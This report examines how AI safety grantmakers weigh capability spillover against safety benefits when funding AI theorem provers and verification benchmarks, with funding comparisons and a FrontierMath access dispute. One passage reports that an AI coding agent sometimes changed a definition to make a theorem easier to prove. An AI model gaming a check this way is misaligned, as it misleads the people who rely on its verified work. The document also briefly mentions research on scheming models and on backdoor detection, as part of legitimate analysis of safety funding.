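The best evidence would be a published refusal of a named prover project, with capability spillover as the stated reason. A written rule against work that raises general AI ability is weaker evidence, since the funder may never have applied it to a prover. A list of priorities that omits provers is weaker still, because the funder may have omitted them for other reasons or never thought of them. An individual's comment shows that somebody holds the view, but not that the view determined any funding decision.

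Grantmakers rarely publish refusals. The Long-Term Future Fund has released lists of projects that it narrowly accepted or rejected, but it fictionalizes the entries to keep applicants anonymous. One list has nine projects costing between $6,000 and $175,000. They include a book on international law, a benchmark for goal-directed behaviour in language models and work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but no theorem prover.

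The project nearest to formal methods, which is also the cheapest, would have a researcher with a full-time job spend weekends trying to replace components inside a language model with Python programs that people can read. The fund does not reveal which of the nine it turned down, so the list cannot show that it ever rejected a prover, or that anyone ever asked it to pay for one.

Managers of the fund have discussed spillover in public, speaking for themselves. They all consider it, but they disagree about how much it should count against a project's benefits. One doubted that any attempt to improve the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing good overall, and thought the most obvious way to do harm was to advance capabilities more than safety. People who weigh spillover this way could accept one prover project and reject another.

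### A rule against safety as a by-product

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), does contain a written rule. NSF offered $20 million over two years for research on AI systems that can be shown with high confidence to be safe. Its partners were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme, and NSF later announced awards worth $10.9 million.

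NSF would not consider proposals that made AI safer mainly as "a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety". It gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric. A proposal to make a medical chatbot more accurate in general would therefore be out of scope, even if a more accurate chatbot would give less harmful advice.

The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika had set out a similar principle a year earlier in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They argued that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and were wary of projects that advance safety only by advancing capabilities. They called the unwanted gains "capabilities externalities", another name for capability spillover.

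NSF's rule in effect favours people who use proofs over people who build better provers. A proposal to raise the share of theorems an AI can prove, on the grounds that better provers will one day help people verify other AI systems, would probably fail, but a proposal to prove that a neural network controls a particular machine safely would fit well. NSF listed verification among the mathematical techniques it had in mind and was willing to accept a mathematical proof as evidence of safety. It also required each team to explain which AI components it would study and what safety meant for the whole system.

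NSF was not confident that proofs alone would be enough. It thought that verifying an AI component for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible", and expected many teams to rely on tests under realistic but pessimistic conditions instead. A funder can share this doubt about feasibility without worrying about spillover.

The rule is also narrower than a ban on spillover, because it depends only on how a project makes AI safer. Suppose a team invents a way to read a model's internal reasoning and uses it to catch dangerous plans. If AI companies then use the same method to train stronger models, the spillover could be large. The exclusion still would not apply, because the safety benefit would be direct.

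### One grantmaker who names spillover as a reason

*My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, goes further. Its anonymous author gives away a private donor's money, mostly in grants under $50,000, and cares almost entirely about the danger that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will pursue goals nobody intended.

In the post, the grantmaker is mostly unenthusiastic about several kinds of work, three of them partly because of spillover. The grantmaker thinks evaluations of AI models have "notable capabilities externalities", already receive far too much money, and cannot solve the main problem. Theories of how machine learning works could greatly speed up AI without helping alignment (the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend) enough to compensate. The grantmaker would still consider such a theory if it came with a clear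 path to aligning superintelligence.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. The grantmaker considers this research harmful to fund, with rare exceptions, because it expects researchers to understand models well enough to make them dangerously powerful before they understand them well enough to make them safe.

Someone could make the same objection to provers, which may help AI companies before anyone has built a gatekeeper that uses them. But the post does not mention provers, and the grantmaker also wants automated research systems to develop theory aimed at proving properties of superintelligent AI. Such a system would have to be very good at mathematics. Even a grantmaker with unusually strong views on spillover might therefore support a prover if the applicant could explain how it would serve that goal.

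### What Coefficient Giving left out

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call offered much more money. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, the guide to the call, describes all 21 research areas. None is about provers or autoformalization, but mathematics comes up in several places.

In one area, researchers would use information about a model's internal workings to estimate how often it does something too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model misbehaves once in a billion prompts, for example, a tester who tries a million will probably see nothing. In another area, researchers would develop theories of why training leads a model to generalise in one way and not another, and of how likely training is to produce a model that schemes against its developers.

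One suggested project involves formal proofs about very small neural networks. It would test whether researchers can write shorter proofs about a network's behaviour when they better understand how it works. In all these cases people would use mathematics to study AI rather than build a prover, which is an AI that does mathematics.

Open Philanthropy was cautious about theory in general. It thought it made more sense to answer questions about current language models by "running thorough experiments than by doing math or theorizing" where possible. It made an exception for questions that experiments cannot settle, such as what a model would do across every possible input. Dalrymple wanted proofs for the same reason, but he drew a much more ambitious conclusion.

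The guide has no general rule against work that improves capabilities, and Open Philanthropy invited some research that could improve them. Researchers who understand a model's internals might find parts of its weights that are only noise, and Open Philanthropy noted that removing the noise could improve performance. It also preferred new training methods that had some chance of using computing power as efficiently as current ones. A funder that put avoiding spillover above almost everything else probably wouldn't make these requests, though Open Philanthropy could still have had a specific worry about provers.

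The funder also set a high bar for three other areas, but for different reasons. These were designing more transparent kinds of model, clarifying the risks from powerful AI, and finding new ways to align superintelligence. It wrote that each of the first two had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that the third had not made clear progress. It also warned that its staff might not have the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. A prover project could easily raise the same concerns about tractability and expertise.

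In the main call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards subjects its evaluators already knew, and said the list was not meant to rank the most important research. Every project had to study language models or offer insights that might apply to them. A project to build a prover on a language model could meet that condition, but a project to add theorems to Lean's library would have struggled to meet it.

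Lack of familiarity and doubts about tractability therefore explain the omission at least as well as concern about spillover does. The funder's staff may have discussed spillover privately, but nothing in the call suggests that it was the deciding factor.

### Why spillover might outweigh the benefits

The worry about provers is older than any of these calls. *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, a LessWrong post, raised it soon after the Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics opened. The post begins with the hope that better tools for proofs might make an AI's motives easier to understand, then turns to the question of whether anyone can limit what an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could do.

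The post starts from the weaknesses of language models at the time. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could use the text it had already written as a kind of memory, but ordinary words are imprecise and much of its training data rambled. A proved theorem is a far more precise memory, and mathematicians build each new theorem on earlier ones. A model that learned to predict what follows from a set of assumptions might therefore learn to develop long chains of thought, and the post's author saw no way to be sure that it would reason only about mathematics. The post's title is a question about whether progress in this field is beneficial, and one person answered that it was unlikely to be.

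Part of this argument is out of date. AI companies have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning in ordinary language, so it is no longer obvious that models need formal proofs to improve. The case against funding provers still rests on the general claim that skill at proofs carries over to other tasks, which does not depend on GPT-3's weaknesses.

If the skill does carry over, provers could speed up AI research and leave people less time to learn how to control the resulting systems. A funder who accepts this argument will want a large safety benefit in return, but much of the promised benefit depends on more than the prover. Before a prover can restrain a misaligned AI, somebody has to supply an accurate world model and a good specification, and developers have to agree to use the gatekeeper.

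Some of the people most worried about superintelligence don't expect proofs to make it safe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* is a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The page answers "No." It calls a proof that a superintelligence will be good "probably not possible even in principle", because people might be wrong about how the real world works. Dickson raised the same problem about ARIA's original plan. The problem lowers the expected benefit of a prover but doesn't add to the expected harm.

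A simple calculation shows what the funder has to compare:

```
fund the prover only if   p × B > q × H

p = chance that the safety plan works      B = benefit if it does
q = chance that the prover speeds up       H = harm if it does
    dangerous AI
```

Suppose a funder thinks the plan has a one-in-ten chance of working and is certain that the prover will speed up dangerous AI. The benefit then has to be more than ten times as large as the harm. If the funder thinks the chance of a speed-up is only one in five, the benefit has to be just over twice as large. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why calling the safety plan speculative is not enough to justify staying away. The harm is also uncertain, because better proofs would have to lead to better reasoning, then to faster AI research, and finally to a worse outcome for people.

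The calculation also leaves out benefits that do not depend on a gatekeeper. A verified cryptographic library protects its users even if no one aligns a superintelligence. So a funder who cares about cybersecurity should be easier to persuade than one who, like the anonymous grantmaker, considers unaligned superintelligence far more important than every other danger from AI.

### The argument over the AI for Math Fund

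In December 2024, commenters on LessWrong argued over many of these points under Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement of the AI for Math Fund. One began by writing that it was "not actually clear that we actually should want to advance AI for maths".

A defender of the research replied that it was critical for guaranteed safe AI (the approach behind ARIA's original programme) and for many other plans that do more than extend current training methods. The defender agreed that all progress in AI carried some risk, but thought this kind was better than most and asked for a more specific account of the harm.

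The answer was that provers might improve automated AI research and so bring forward an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. The defender thought this plausible but said that programming ability was "actually a bigger deal". The defender was also unsure whether systems based on language models could set off such an explosion at all.

The comparison with programming helps a funder choose between the two fields. It is less helpful to a funder deciding whether to fund provers at all, since a smaller danger may still be too large. It also leaves out the overlap between the skills. A Lean proof is itself code, and practice at writing proofs may help a model write other code.

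One critic argued that guaranteed safe AI was too speculative to count for much in the fund's favour. That left little to offset the harm of drawing mathematically minded people into thinking about AI capabilities. The critic also predicted that the fund would mostly attract people who wanted to press ahead without much reflection.

Whether that is a real harm depends on what those people would have done otherwise. A number theorist who had never worked on AI would be a new recruit to the field, but a machine-learning researcher who moved from chatbots to Lean would already be working in it. The critics offered no evidence about which kind of person the fund would attract. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund suspects nearly the opposite effect among safety researchers, with more of them joining AI companies when independent grants are scarce.

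The same comment also suggested that the fund might not matter much, except by slightly speeding up an inevitable development before a company such as DeepMind completed it. This weakens the case against the fund, because if the advance was coming anyway, the grants could bring only a little of the harm forward. The main remaining objection would be the effect on people's careers.

The defender answered that every technology is speculative while people are still developing it, and that engineers already used closely related methods to check real systems. The defender then challenged the critics to name a less speculative plan for dealing with superintelligence. The defender's list of alternatives, which the defender admitted was uncharitable, included persuading everyone to stop forever, trusting that nobody would turn AI into an agent, and relying on other AIs to supervise it.

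This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses guaranteed safe AI only because it might fail. It does not settle what to fund, because the alternatives have different side effects. A campaign to stop AI development may be just as unlikely to succeed, but it would not improve any model's reasoning.

In their best argument, the critics preferred to create safety guarantees first and then "plug in AI capabilities once they arise anyway". Suppose a grant makes a prover available six months early, but nobody will have the world models and specifications for a gatekeeper for another three years. An AI company can use the prover for its own research immediately, while the gatekeeper's builders gain nothing from having it early. Money spent on specifications would instead shorten the three-year wait.

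The defender replied that the plan was already to plug in AI capabilities later, but that this would need "at least some non-trivial advances in AI capabilities" to work. The defender also recommended reading the current programme thesis, presumably ARIA's. The defender had a point, because people designing a toolkit for AI provers need reasonably good provers to test it on. But they could use provers that someone else had paid for, so a safety funder would not necessarily have to build its own.

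About a year later, ARIA moved its machine-learning money to tooling, adopting much of the critics' division of labour. It also encouraged AI companies to train on its tools, which the critics might have liked much less.

Nobody in the exchange claimed to speak for a grantmaker. One participant wanted "more careful engagement with this question". The participants mostly listed considerations and didn't estimate how large any of them were.

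### Other reasons to say no

A grantmaker can believe that provers are harmless and still decline to fund them. Rajarshi, of the University of Bonn, sought a stipend through Manifund to produce human-written formal proofs as training data for AI. When he asked for feedback on a forum, a reader replied that he had not explained why more contributions to Lean's library would be good for AI safety. The reader thought the project dealt with the risks from "AI being dumb rather than AI being smart", and considered the risks from smart AI more important for human survival.

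That objection would stand even if the data had no effect on general AI ability. Each reason for declining a prover project calls for a different answer:

| Reason for declining | What might change the funder's mind |
|---|---|
| Capability spillover | Evidence that skill at proofs does not carry over to AI research, or that the grant would barely speed anything up |
| Low chance of success | A gatekeeper that works on a real system |
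| No clear link to misaligned AI | A plan for using the proofs to restrain such an AI |
| Too little expertise to judge proposals | Advisers who know formal methods |
| Enough money from other funders | The departure of one of those funders |
| Cost | A smaller project |

Cost alone could keep the smaller funders away. The AI for Math Fund's first grants averaged about $620,000, more than three times the size of the largest of the nine projects on the Long-Term Future Fund's list and over 12 times what the anonymous grantmaker usually gives. Coefficient Giving, which expected to make grants of $50,000 to $5 million, could have afforded such projects. But by the time its 2025 call closed, XTX and ARIA had committed money to the field, and a safety funder could reasonably have concluded that its own money would do more good elsewhere.

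Some funders interested in AI security do include theorem provers. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, has invited proposals for technology to secure AI systems and critical infrastructure. It lists theorem proving as foundational work it would welcome, along with methods for detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

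## What mathematical work do safety grantmakers fund all the same?

Safety grantmakers fund some AI mathematics, mostly tests of what AI can prove, precise statements for it to prove, and proofs about software that people want to protect. They rarely explain why they accept the risk of capability spillover, so the best evidence of their reasoning is usually what each grant paid for.

### Open Philanthropy's grant for FrontierMath

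In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a $70,000 grant to improve FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished problems that the non-profit Epoch AI uses to test AI models. According to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025), Epoch planned a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt some of the problems, to set a baseline for AI scores. The grant also paid for work to make sure the benchmark measured everything models could do. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under risks from advanced AI.

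The grant record contains nothing about spillover, but a human baseline gives developers no new problems to train on, and it helps everyone else interpret the scores.

The $70,000 is also a tiny part of what the grantmaker gives Epoch. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $47.8 million from the grantmaker since 2022, mostly for general support, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch acknowledges that many of its projects, including FrontierMath, may advance AI. It takes no position on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and does the work because it puts public understanding of AI first. A safety funder that gives Epoch general support in effect accepts the same trade-off.

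### Who could see the problems

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot of FrontierMath, and OpenAI then paid Epoch AI to develop the benchmark. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and can see the solutions to all but 50. OpenAI gets only the questions for those 50, so that Epoch can test models on problems whose solutions no AI developer has.

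The public first heard of OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, when the company announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, to prevent leaks. Many did not know that OpenAI was the sponsor. The contractor argued that, before deciding whether to take part, they should have known their work might help improve AI.

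Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In its later statement, Epoch said the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could say this without naming the company, but the second makes Epoch more responsible for what its contributors didn't know.

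Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. When a reader urged Epoch to get this in writing, one of the contributors doubted that it would help, because outsiders might have no way to check and developers often fail to notice that they are training on a particular dataset. Epoch's lead mathematician believed o3's score was genuine but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test, for which it was still preparing the 50 problems.

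Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started. It kept working with OpenAI, which had already commissioned harder problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update corrected errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the collection, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

Open Philanthropy recommended its grant about two months after the dispute became public, so it evidently did not consider OpenAI's access a reason not to recommend it.

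### How a test can help to train a model

A benchmark can speed up AI development even if nobody trains a model on its questions. Suppose a developer tries 30 changes to its training method on small models, tests each on the same 250 problems, and keeps the change that gives the best score. The developer has used the problems to find a better method, which it can then apply to a much larger model.

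This only works if the developer can run the test whenever it likes. If Epoch kept the problems and tested only finished models, the developer would get a single score after it had made most of the decisions. Several commenters on the LessWrong post thought this difference mattered more than the promise not to train on the data.

Another commenter wondered why it mattered, since OpenAI already had many hard problems. The answer was that very difficult, high-quality benchmarks are much scarcer than training data. But one person who explained the danger still thought FrontierMath did more good than harm, because informing the world about AI progress was worth speeding it up somewhat. This argument is the most plausible safety case for Open Philanthropy's grant, though nobody in the discussion had a way to measure either effect.

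Benchmarks that a proof assistant can mark are even easier to train on. A developer needs the answers to mark an ordinary mathematics test, so Epoch can protect its 50 problems by withholding the solutions. A proof assistant can check a proof without a reference solution, so a developer can train on the problem statements alone.

### ARIA's benchmarks for verified software

ARIA has paid for two benchmarks of this kind through its "opportunity seeds", small grants outside the Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 of them, worth up to £500,000 each, so together they cost at most £7.5 million. Several use mathematics to study AI itself. For example, Vanessa Kosoy is developing a theory of alignment based on the mathematics of learning, and a team from Manchester and Birmingham is verifying AI safety at the hardware level.

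ARIA's *Opportunity seed funding call Mathematics for Safe AI* excluded ideas likely to happen without the agency's support. It also required winners, by default, to release their work openly. AI companies can therefore use the results without asking, and ARIA cannot easily argue that the companies would have had the same benchmarks anyway.

**FV-Spec.** The software company Galois built this benchmark from tests that programmers had already written for their own code. An ordinary test checks one case, such as whether a program sorts the list 3, 1, 2 correctly. A property-based test states a general rule and tries it on many random inputs. The rule is already close to a specification, and in Lean it becomes a theorem with a gap where the proof should go:

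```
theorem isort_ordered (l : List Int) :
    (isort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by sorry

theorem isort_same_items (l : List Int) :
    (isort l).Perm l := by sorry
```

The first theorem states that the sorted list is in order. The second states that it has the same items as the original list, which rules out a program that always returns an empty list. The word `sorry` marks a missing proof, which the AI has to supply unless it can disprove the statement.

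Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) collected 54,345 tests from public Python projects for *FVSpec*. Most were copies, many of them from the machine-learning library PyTorch, and the released collection has 7,413 distinct tests. AI agents translated 2,623 of these into Lean, often in several versions, producing 9,415 challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 solved an average of 70% of a sample of easy challenges and 49% of a sample of hard ones.

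The translations are not always faithful. In one test, the original program stores public alerts by reference number, so a new alert replaces an old one with the same number. The Lean version adds each alert to the end of a list, and its theorem states that adding the alerts one by one gives back the same list. The theorem is true and easy to prove, but it doesn't cover how new alerts replace old ones. The translation still scored 0.75 out of 1 on the team's automatic measure of faithfulness.

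Dougherty and colleagues justify the work on safety grounds. Several plans for safe AI depend on formal verification, but there is little evidence that AI can automate it. They write that before AI can do so, the field would need good benchmarks "on which to train". Better provers are therefore one of the project's aims.

Their best answer to the worry about spillover is that verifying software takes different skills from abstract mathematics, such as understanding how programs and libraries behave, so the benchmark is less likely to improve mathematical reasoning in general. But an AI that understands programs better may also be better at writing them or breaking into them. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* lists long-horizon reasoning among the weaknesses that benchmarks have exposed in frontier models, and progress on that would help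 with almost any complicated task.

**SFBench.** This seed went to Jason Gross, of the company Theorem, and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. In January 2026 Gross's team released a Lean translation of all 1,276 statements in a textbook written for the proof assistant Rocq. Another Lean forum user linked to the results under the name "sfbench-pt1", which suggests they are the first part of the benchmark.

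For each statement, a program works out the conditions a correct translation must satisfy. An AI writes the Lean version, and another program converts it back into Rocq. The AI then has to prove that the converted version is equivalent to the original. The grader also checks that the AI hasn't added assumptions.

The team counted two statements as equivalent only if their parts corresponded. Otherwise, any two true statements would be equivalent, and "true" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct". This requirement catches the kind of mistranslation that FV-Spec's measure missed, but it is possible only because the textbook was already in a formal language.

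According to Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI handled 97% of the statements without help. Most of the rest depended on six very difficult ones, which took people about 15 hours. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken one person 2.75 years by hand. Gross (2026) warned in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* that the test is strict enough to favour translations that copy the original's structure over natural Lean code.

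Theorem says the same setup can evaluate and train models, and expects such training environments to bring "rapid capability gains" in writing verified software. On safety, it argues that people could define correctness once for a whole class of tasks, such as translation, instead of reviewing every piece of code an AI writes.

ARIA has not published a separate assessment of spillover for either seed. But by late 2025 it wanted AI companies to train on its own verification tools, so it would probably consider it a success if they trained on these benchmarks too.

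### People write the statements, AI writes the proofs

A much smaller project on Manifund deals with the part of the work that Lean cannot check. In 2026 a mathematician asked for $7,000 to $30,000 to formalize existing AI safety theory in Lean. Possible material included Kosoy's research and older work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, such as a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims.

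The applicant would write each definition and theorem without AI, first in ordinary mathematical language and then in Lean. AI would write most of the proofs, and a separate program would check that they proved exactly the statements the applicant had written. The applicant had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

The Lean files would also include small theorems that test the definitions. For "odd", these might state that 3 is odd and 4 is not. The faulty definition, n = k + 1, would fail the second test because 4 is 3 + 1. Such tests can't prove that a definition is right, but they make some mistakes much easier to notice.

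The applicant admitted that AI safety theory needs good definitions and conjectures more than proofs. Nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system, and writing existing ideas in Lean won't produce one. The applicant mainly hoped to build skills and tools that people would need once AI became less trustworthy at translating their intentions.

In early August 2026, grantmaking.ai had a $15,000 offer pending. It makes grants through Manifund on the advice of individual recommenders. The offer would pay for three months at the applicant's higher monthly rate. The spillover would probably be very small, because the applicant would use existing models and produce a modest number of specialised theorems.

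Grantmaking.ai has also paid $17,800 for a project that gives AI more of the work. Manifund's *Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* describes a plan for several frontier models to propose and prove theorems about the inner workings of language models. They would start with how many attention heads a model needs to represent a given logical function. Attention heads are components that let a model combine information from different parts of a text. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, added $1,920 for AI subscriptions.

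The team wants Lean to check every proof because long AI-written arguments can look convincing and still be wrong. It thinks the project is most likely to fail because the models need so much expert guidance that they do no better than people working in the usual way. The theorems would be of little use outside their subject, but the team also plans to publish its system for coordinating models as they make conjectures and search for proofs. Of these small grants, this one comes closest to funding a general prover.

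### How far the pattern goes

The Beneficial AI Foundation's work also concerns measurement. *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk by one of the foundation's researchers, Theodore Ehrenborg, on two benchmarks for software verification. The larger has 7,141 tasks in Lean and 2,334 in Verus, and ARIA cited it when explaining why general-purpose models were catching up. According to the announcement, the methods behind AI's most impressive mathematical proofs do not transfer directly to software, which is a reason to test software separately.

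The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a reason for safety funders to specialise in this way. It argues that the venture capital going into formal methods will not improve AI security by default, and that people have to apply the new tools to real security problems. Benchmarks and specifications do this more directly than another prover would.

By contrast, Rajarshi's Manifund proposal, *Stipend to produce human formal proof training data for mathematical AI safety*, showed no bids in March 2026. He planned to teach 15 to 20 graduate students to write the formal proofs, and he needed only about €800 to €1,000 a month for six months. It may have been too early for bids, or donors may have agreed with the reader who saw no link to the risks from smart AI.

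Safety funders seem more willing to fund measurement, specifications and defensive software than general provers. ARIA's £22 million for cybersecurity, a much larger sum, fits this pattern because it pays for verified software and for attempts to break it. Concern about spillover is one possible reason for the pattern. Cost is another, since a benchmark or a few months of one person's time costs far less than training a competitive prover, and all these projects could use models that AI companies had already built.

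The two ARIA benchmarks also give a reason not to assume that measurement is safe. Both are public, proof assistants can check the answers (Lean for FV-Spec, Rocq for SFBench), and their creators want developers to train on them.

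## Would AI companies have built these provers anyway?

AI companies probably would have built strong provers without these grants, and by late 2026 they largely had. In April 2025, the manager of DARPA's expMath programme complained that a leading AI model failed at basic mathematics. Eighteen months later, OpenAI released hundreds of research papers that one of its models had written. Companies paid for their own models, but they check much of the work with Lean and its library Mathlib, which donors help fund.

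### One premise, two opposite conclusions

A funder accused of speeding up AI can reply that its grant does little harm because companies will build good provers anyway. If so, the grant also does little good, because mathematicians and software engineers would get a good prover without it. In the LessWrong argument about the AI for Math Fund, a critic treated the inevitability of provers as a reason to worry less about the fund. For Dalrymple, it was a reason to cancel ARIA's £18 million award.

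A simple formula shows how both can follow:

```
net value of a grant = p × (B − H) + D

p = share of the funded capability that would not
    otherwise have appeared in time
B = safety benefit of that capability
H = harm from that capability
D = value of the work in the grant that companies neglect
```

p is close to 0 if a company would have released an equally good prover a month after the funded one, and close to 1 if nobody else would have built one for ten years.

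Since p multiplies both the benefit and the harm, it can't change which is larger. If companies will build provers anyway, p is low, which takes away most of what a prover grant was supposed to achieve for someone who thinks provers do more good than harm. Someone who thinks they do more harm than good can say only that a low p makes the grant less bad, and the reason to fund it has to come from D.

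### An example with £18 million

Suppose two funders are each deciding how to spend £18 million. All the figures here are illustrative, and benefits and harms are measured by their value to society. Both funders put the safety benefit of a new prover at £100 million. The hopeful funder puts the harm at £60 million and the worried one at £140 million. A prover project would also produce a little work that companies neglect, such as carefully written specifications, worth £5 million. Spending the money on neglected tooling instead would produce £30 million worth of such work.

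| Use of the £18 million | p | D | Value to the hopeful funder | Value to the worried funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover, with companies far behind | 0.8 | 5 | 37 | −27 |
| Prover, with companies close behind | 0.1 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Tooling that companies neglect | No prover funded | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The funders disagree strongly about the prover if companies are far behind, but nearly agree that it would achieve less than it costs if companies are close behind. The hopeful funder prefers the prover to the tooling only when p is above about 0.63, where 40p + 5 equals 30, while the worried funder prefers the tooling at any value of p.

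ARIA's 2025 decision fits this pattern. Once Dalrymple believed that p had fallen, ARIA moved the £18 million from the option worth p × (B − H) to the one worth D. It could do so without settling whether provers do more good than harm.

### Effects the formula leaves out

The example assumes that tooling has no effect on what companies' models can do. ARIA hopes it will have one, and if companies do train on its open toolkit, the tooling's value must include part of p × (B − H). If that training gave them 30% of the capability that a funded prover would have added, the worried funder would value the tooling at 18 instead of 30. At 75%, the funder would value it at nothing.

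Grants also fund training. Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, had fewer than 30 employees in January 2026 and planned to grow to 50 to 75, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026). The AI for Math Fund's 29 projects and expMath's 13 teams could easily train more specialists than Harmonic planned to employ. So companies might gain more from the people trained than from the tools, even if p for the tools is close to zero.

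A small grant can influence larger funders too. When Renaissance Philanthropy announced new money for the AI for Math Fund, Tom Kalil said the partnership with XTX was inspiring more investment in formalization in computer science, physics and quantum science. If he is right, the fund's effects, good and bad, extend well beyond the projects it pays for.

The formula also ignores timing, although the harm may come years before the benefit.

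### How the grants compare with private investment

The amount of private investment is a clue to p, which nobody can observe directly. Harmonic raised $100 million in July 2025 at a valuation of nearly $900 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Harmonic raises $100M at nearly $900M valuation to scale AI model* (2025). It raised another $120 million in January 2026. Axiom, which also builds a prover that works in Lean, raised $64 million in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports a further $200 million for Axiom, announced in March 2026, at a valuation of $1.6 billion, more than five times its valuation less than six months earlier.

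DARPA's total spending on expMath is less certain. UCLA received $5 million over three years, according to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026), but the University of Maryland received $2.6 million. If the other awards fall between these two, the total is between $34 million and $65 million.

| Source of money | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
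| AI for Math Fund | $31.5m | Open tools, datasets and research |
| Alex Gerko's 2025 gift | $10m | Lean and Mathlib |
| DARPA, expMath | Probably $34–65m over three years | An AI co-author and tests of it |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | Tooling, theory and applications |
| Investors in Harmonic | $220m in two rounds | The prover Aristotle |
| Investors in Axiom | $264m in two rounds | The prover AxiomProver |

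The public and philanthropic money in the table totals roughly $150–180 million at $1.30 to the pound, and much of it is for things other than provers. Harmonic and Axiom raised $484 million in about nine months. Other companies also raised money, including Pramaana Labs, which according to Lean FRO came out of secrecy in June 2026 with $27 million for verification in Lean.

These investors might supply some of the safety benefit too. Vlad Tenev, who co-founded Harmonic, expects AI to write most software and hardware, with formal proofs included. If companies can sell verified software at a profit, a funder doesn't need to pay for all of it. But in January 2026 Harmonic was still offering Aristotle free and had not announced how or when it would charge. If customers don't appear, investors may lose patience, and p would then rise again, at least for provers that specialise in verification.

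Another reason money is an imperfect guide to p is that $10 million spent on a proof assistant that many companies depend on could change more than $200 million spent on one company's prover. It also matters who reached strong results first and what they used.

### How general-purpose models took the lead

When DARPA gave notice of expMath in early 2025, it had a low opinion of the existing technology. Military & Aerospace Electronics quoted it as saying that automatic translation into formal mathematics showed "poor performance" and could not yet handle graduate-level textbook problems. At an event in April 2025, the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, showed a slide with the claim that o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, "continues to abjectly fail at basic math despite claims of reasoning capabilities". According to The Register's report of the event, quoted in Slashdot's *Could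 a 'Math Genius' AI Co-author Proofs Within Three Years?*, Shafto also said it was "very unclear" whether current AI systems could succeed at what DARPA wanted.

If he was right, p was high and DARPA had good reason to pay. Robin Rowe, a former DARPA research scientist who attended, expected success in under three years, but thought it might take the full three years with language models.

Three months later, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 by OpenAI's account. The contest requires written proofs that can run to several pages, and until that year AI systems had failed badly at such problems, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's model was designed for general-purpose reasoning. In the same month, Aristotle also reached gold standard and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver, both using the proof assistant Lean.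 A company could therefore reach this level with or without a proof assistant.

By February 2026, Shafto, DARPA's programme manager, had changed his mind. His slides for *Autoformalization and the future of math and science* (Shafto, 2026) described "amazing progress" in 2025 and credited Harmonic, Axiom, Math Inc. and Logical Intelligence. He saw companies moving quickly on the problem before DARPA selected its 13 teams on 21 March.

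Some early research results were hard to judge. OpenAI tried a model on problems from the First Proof challenge, but its staff chose the best of several attempts for some of them, and the company admitted that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Later results are much less open to doubt. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances. In September, GPT-6 Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, and a Lean formalization accompanied the result.

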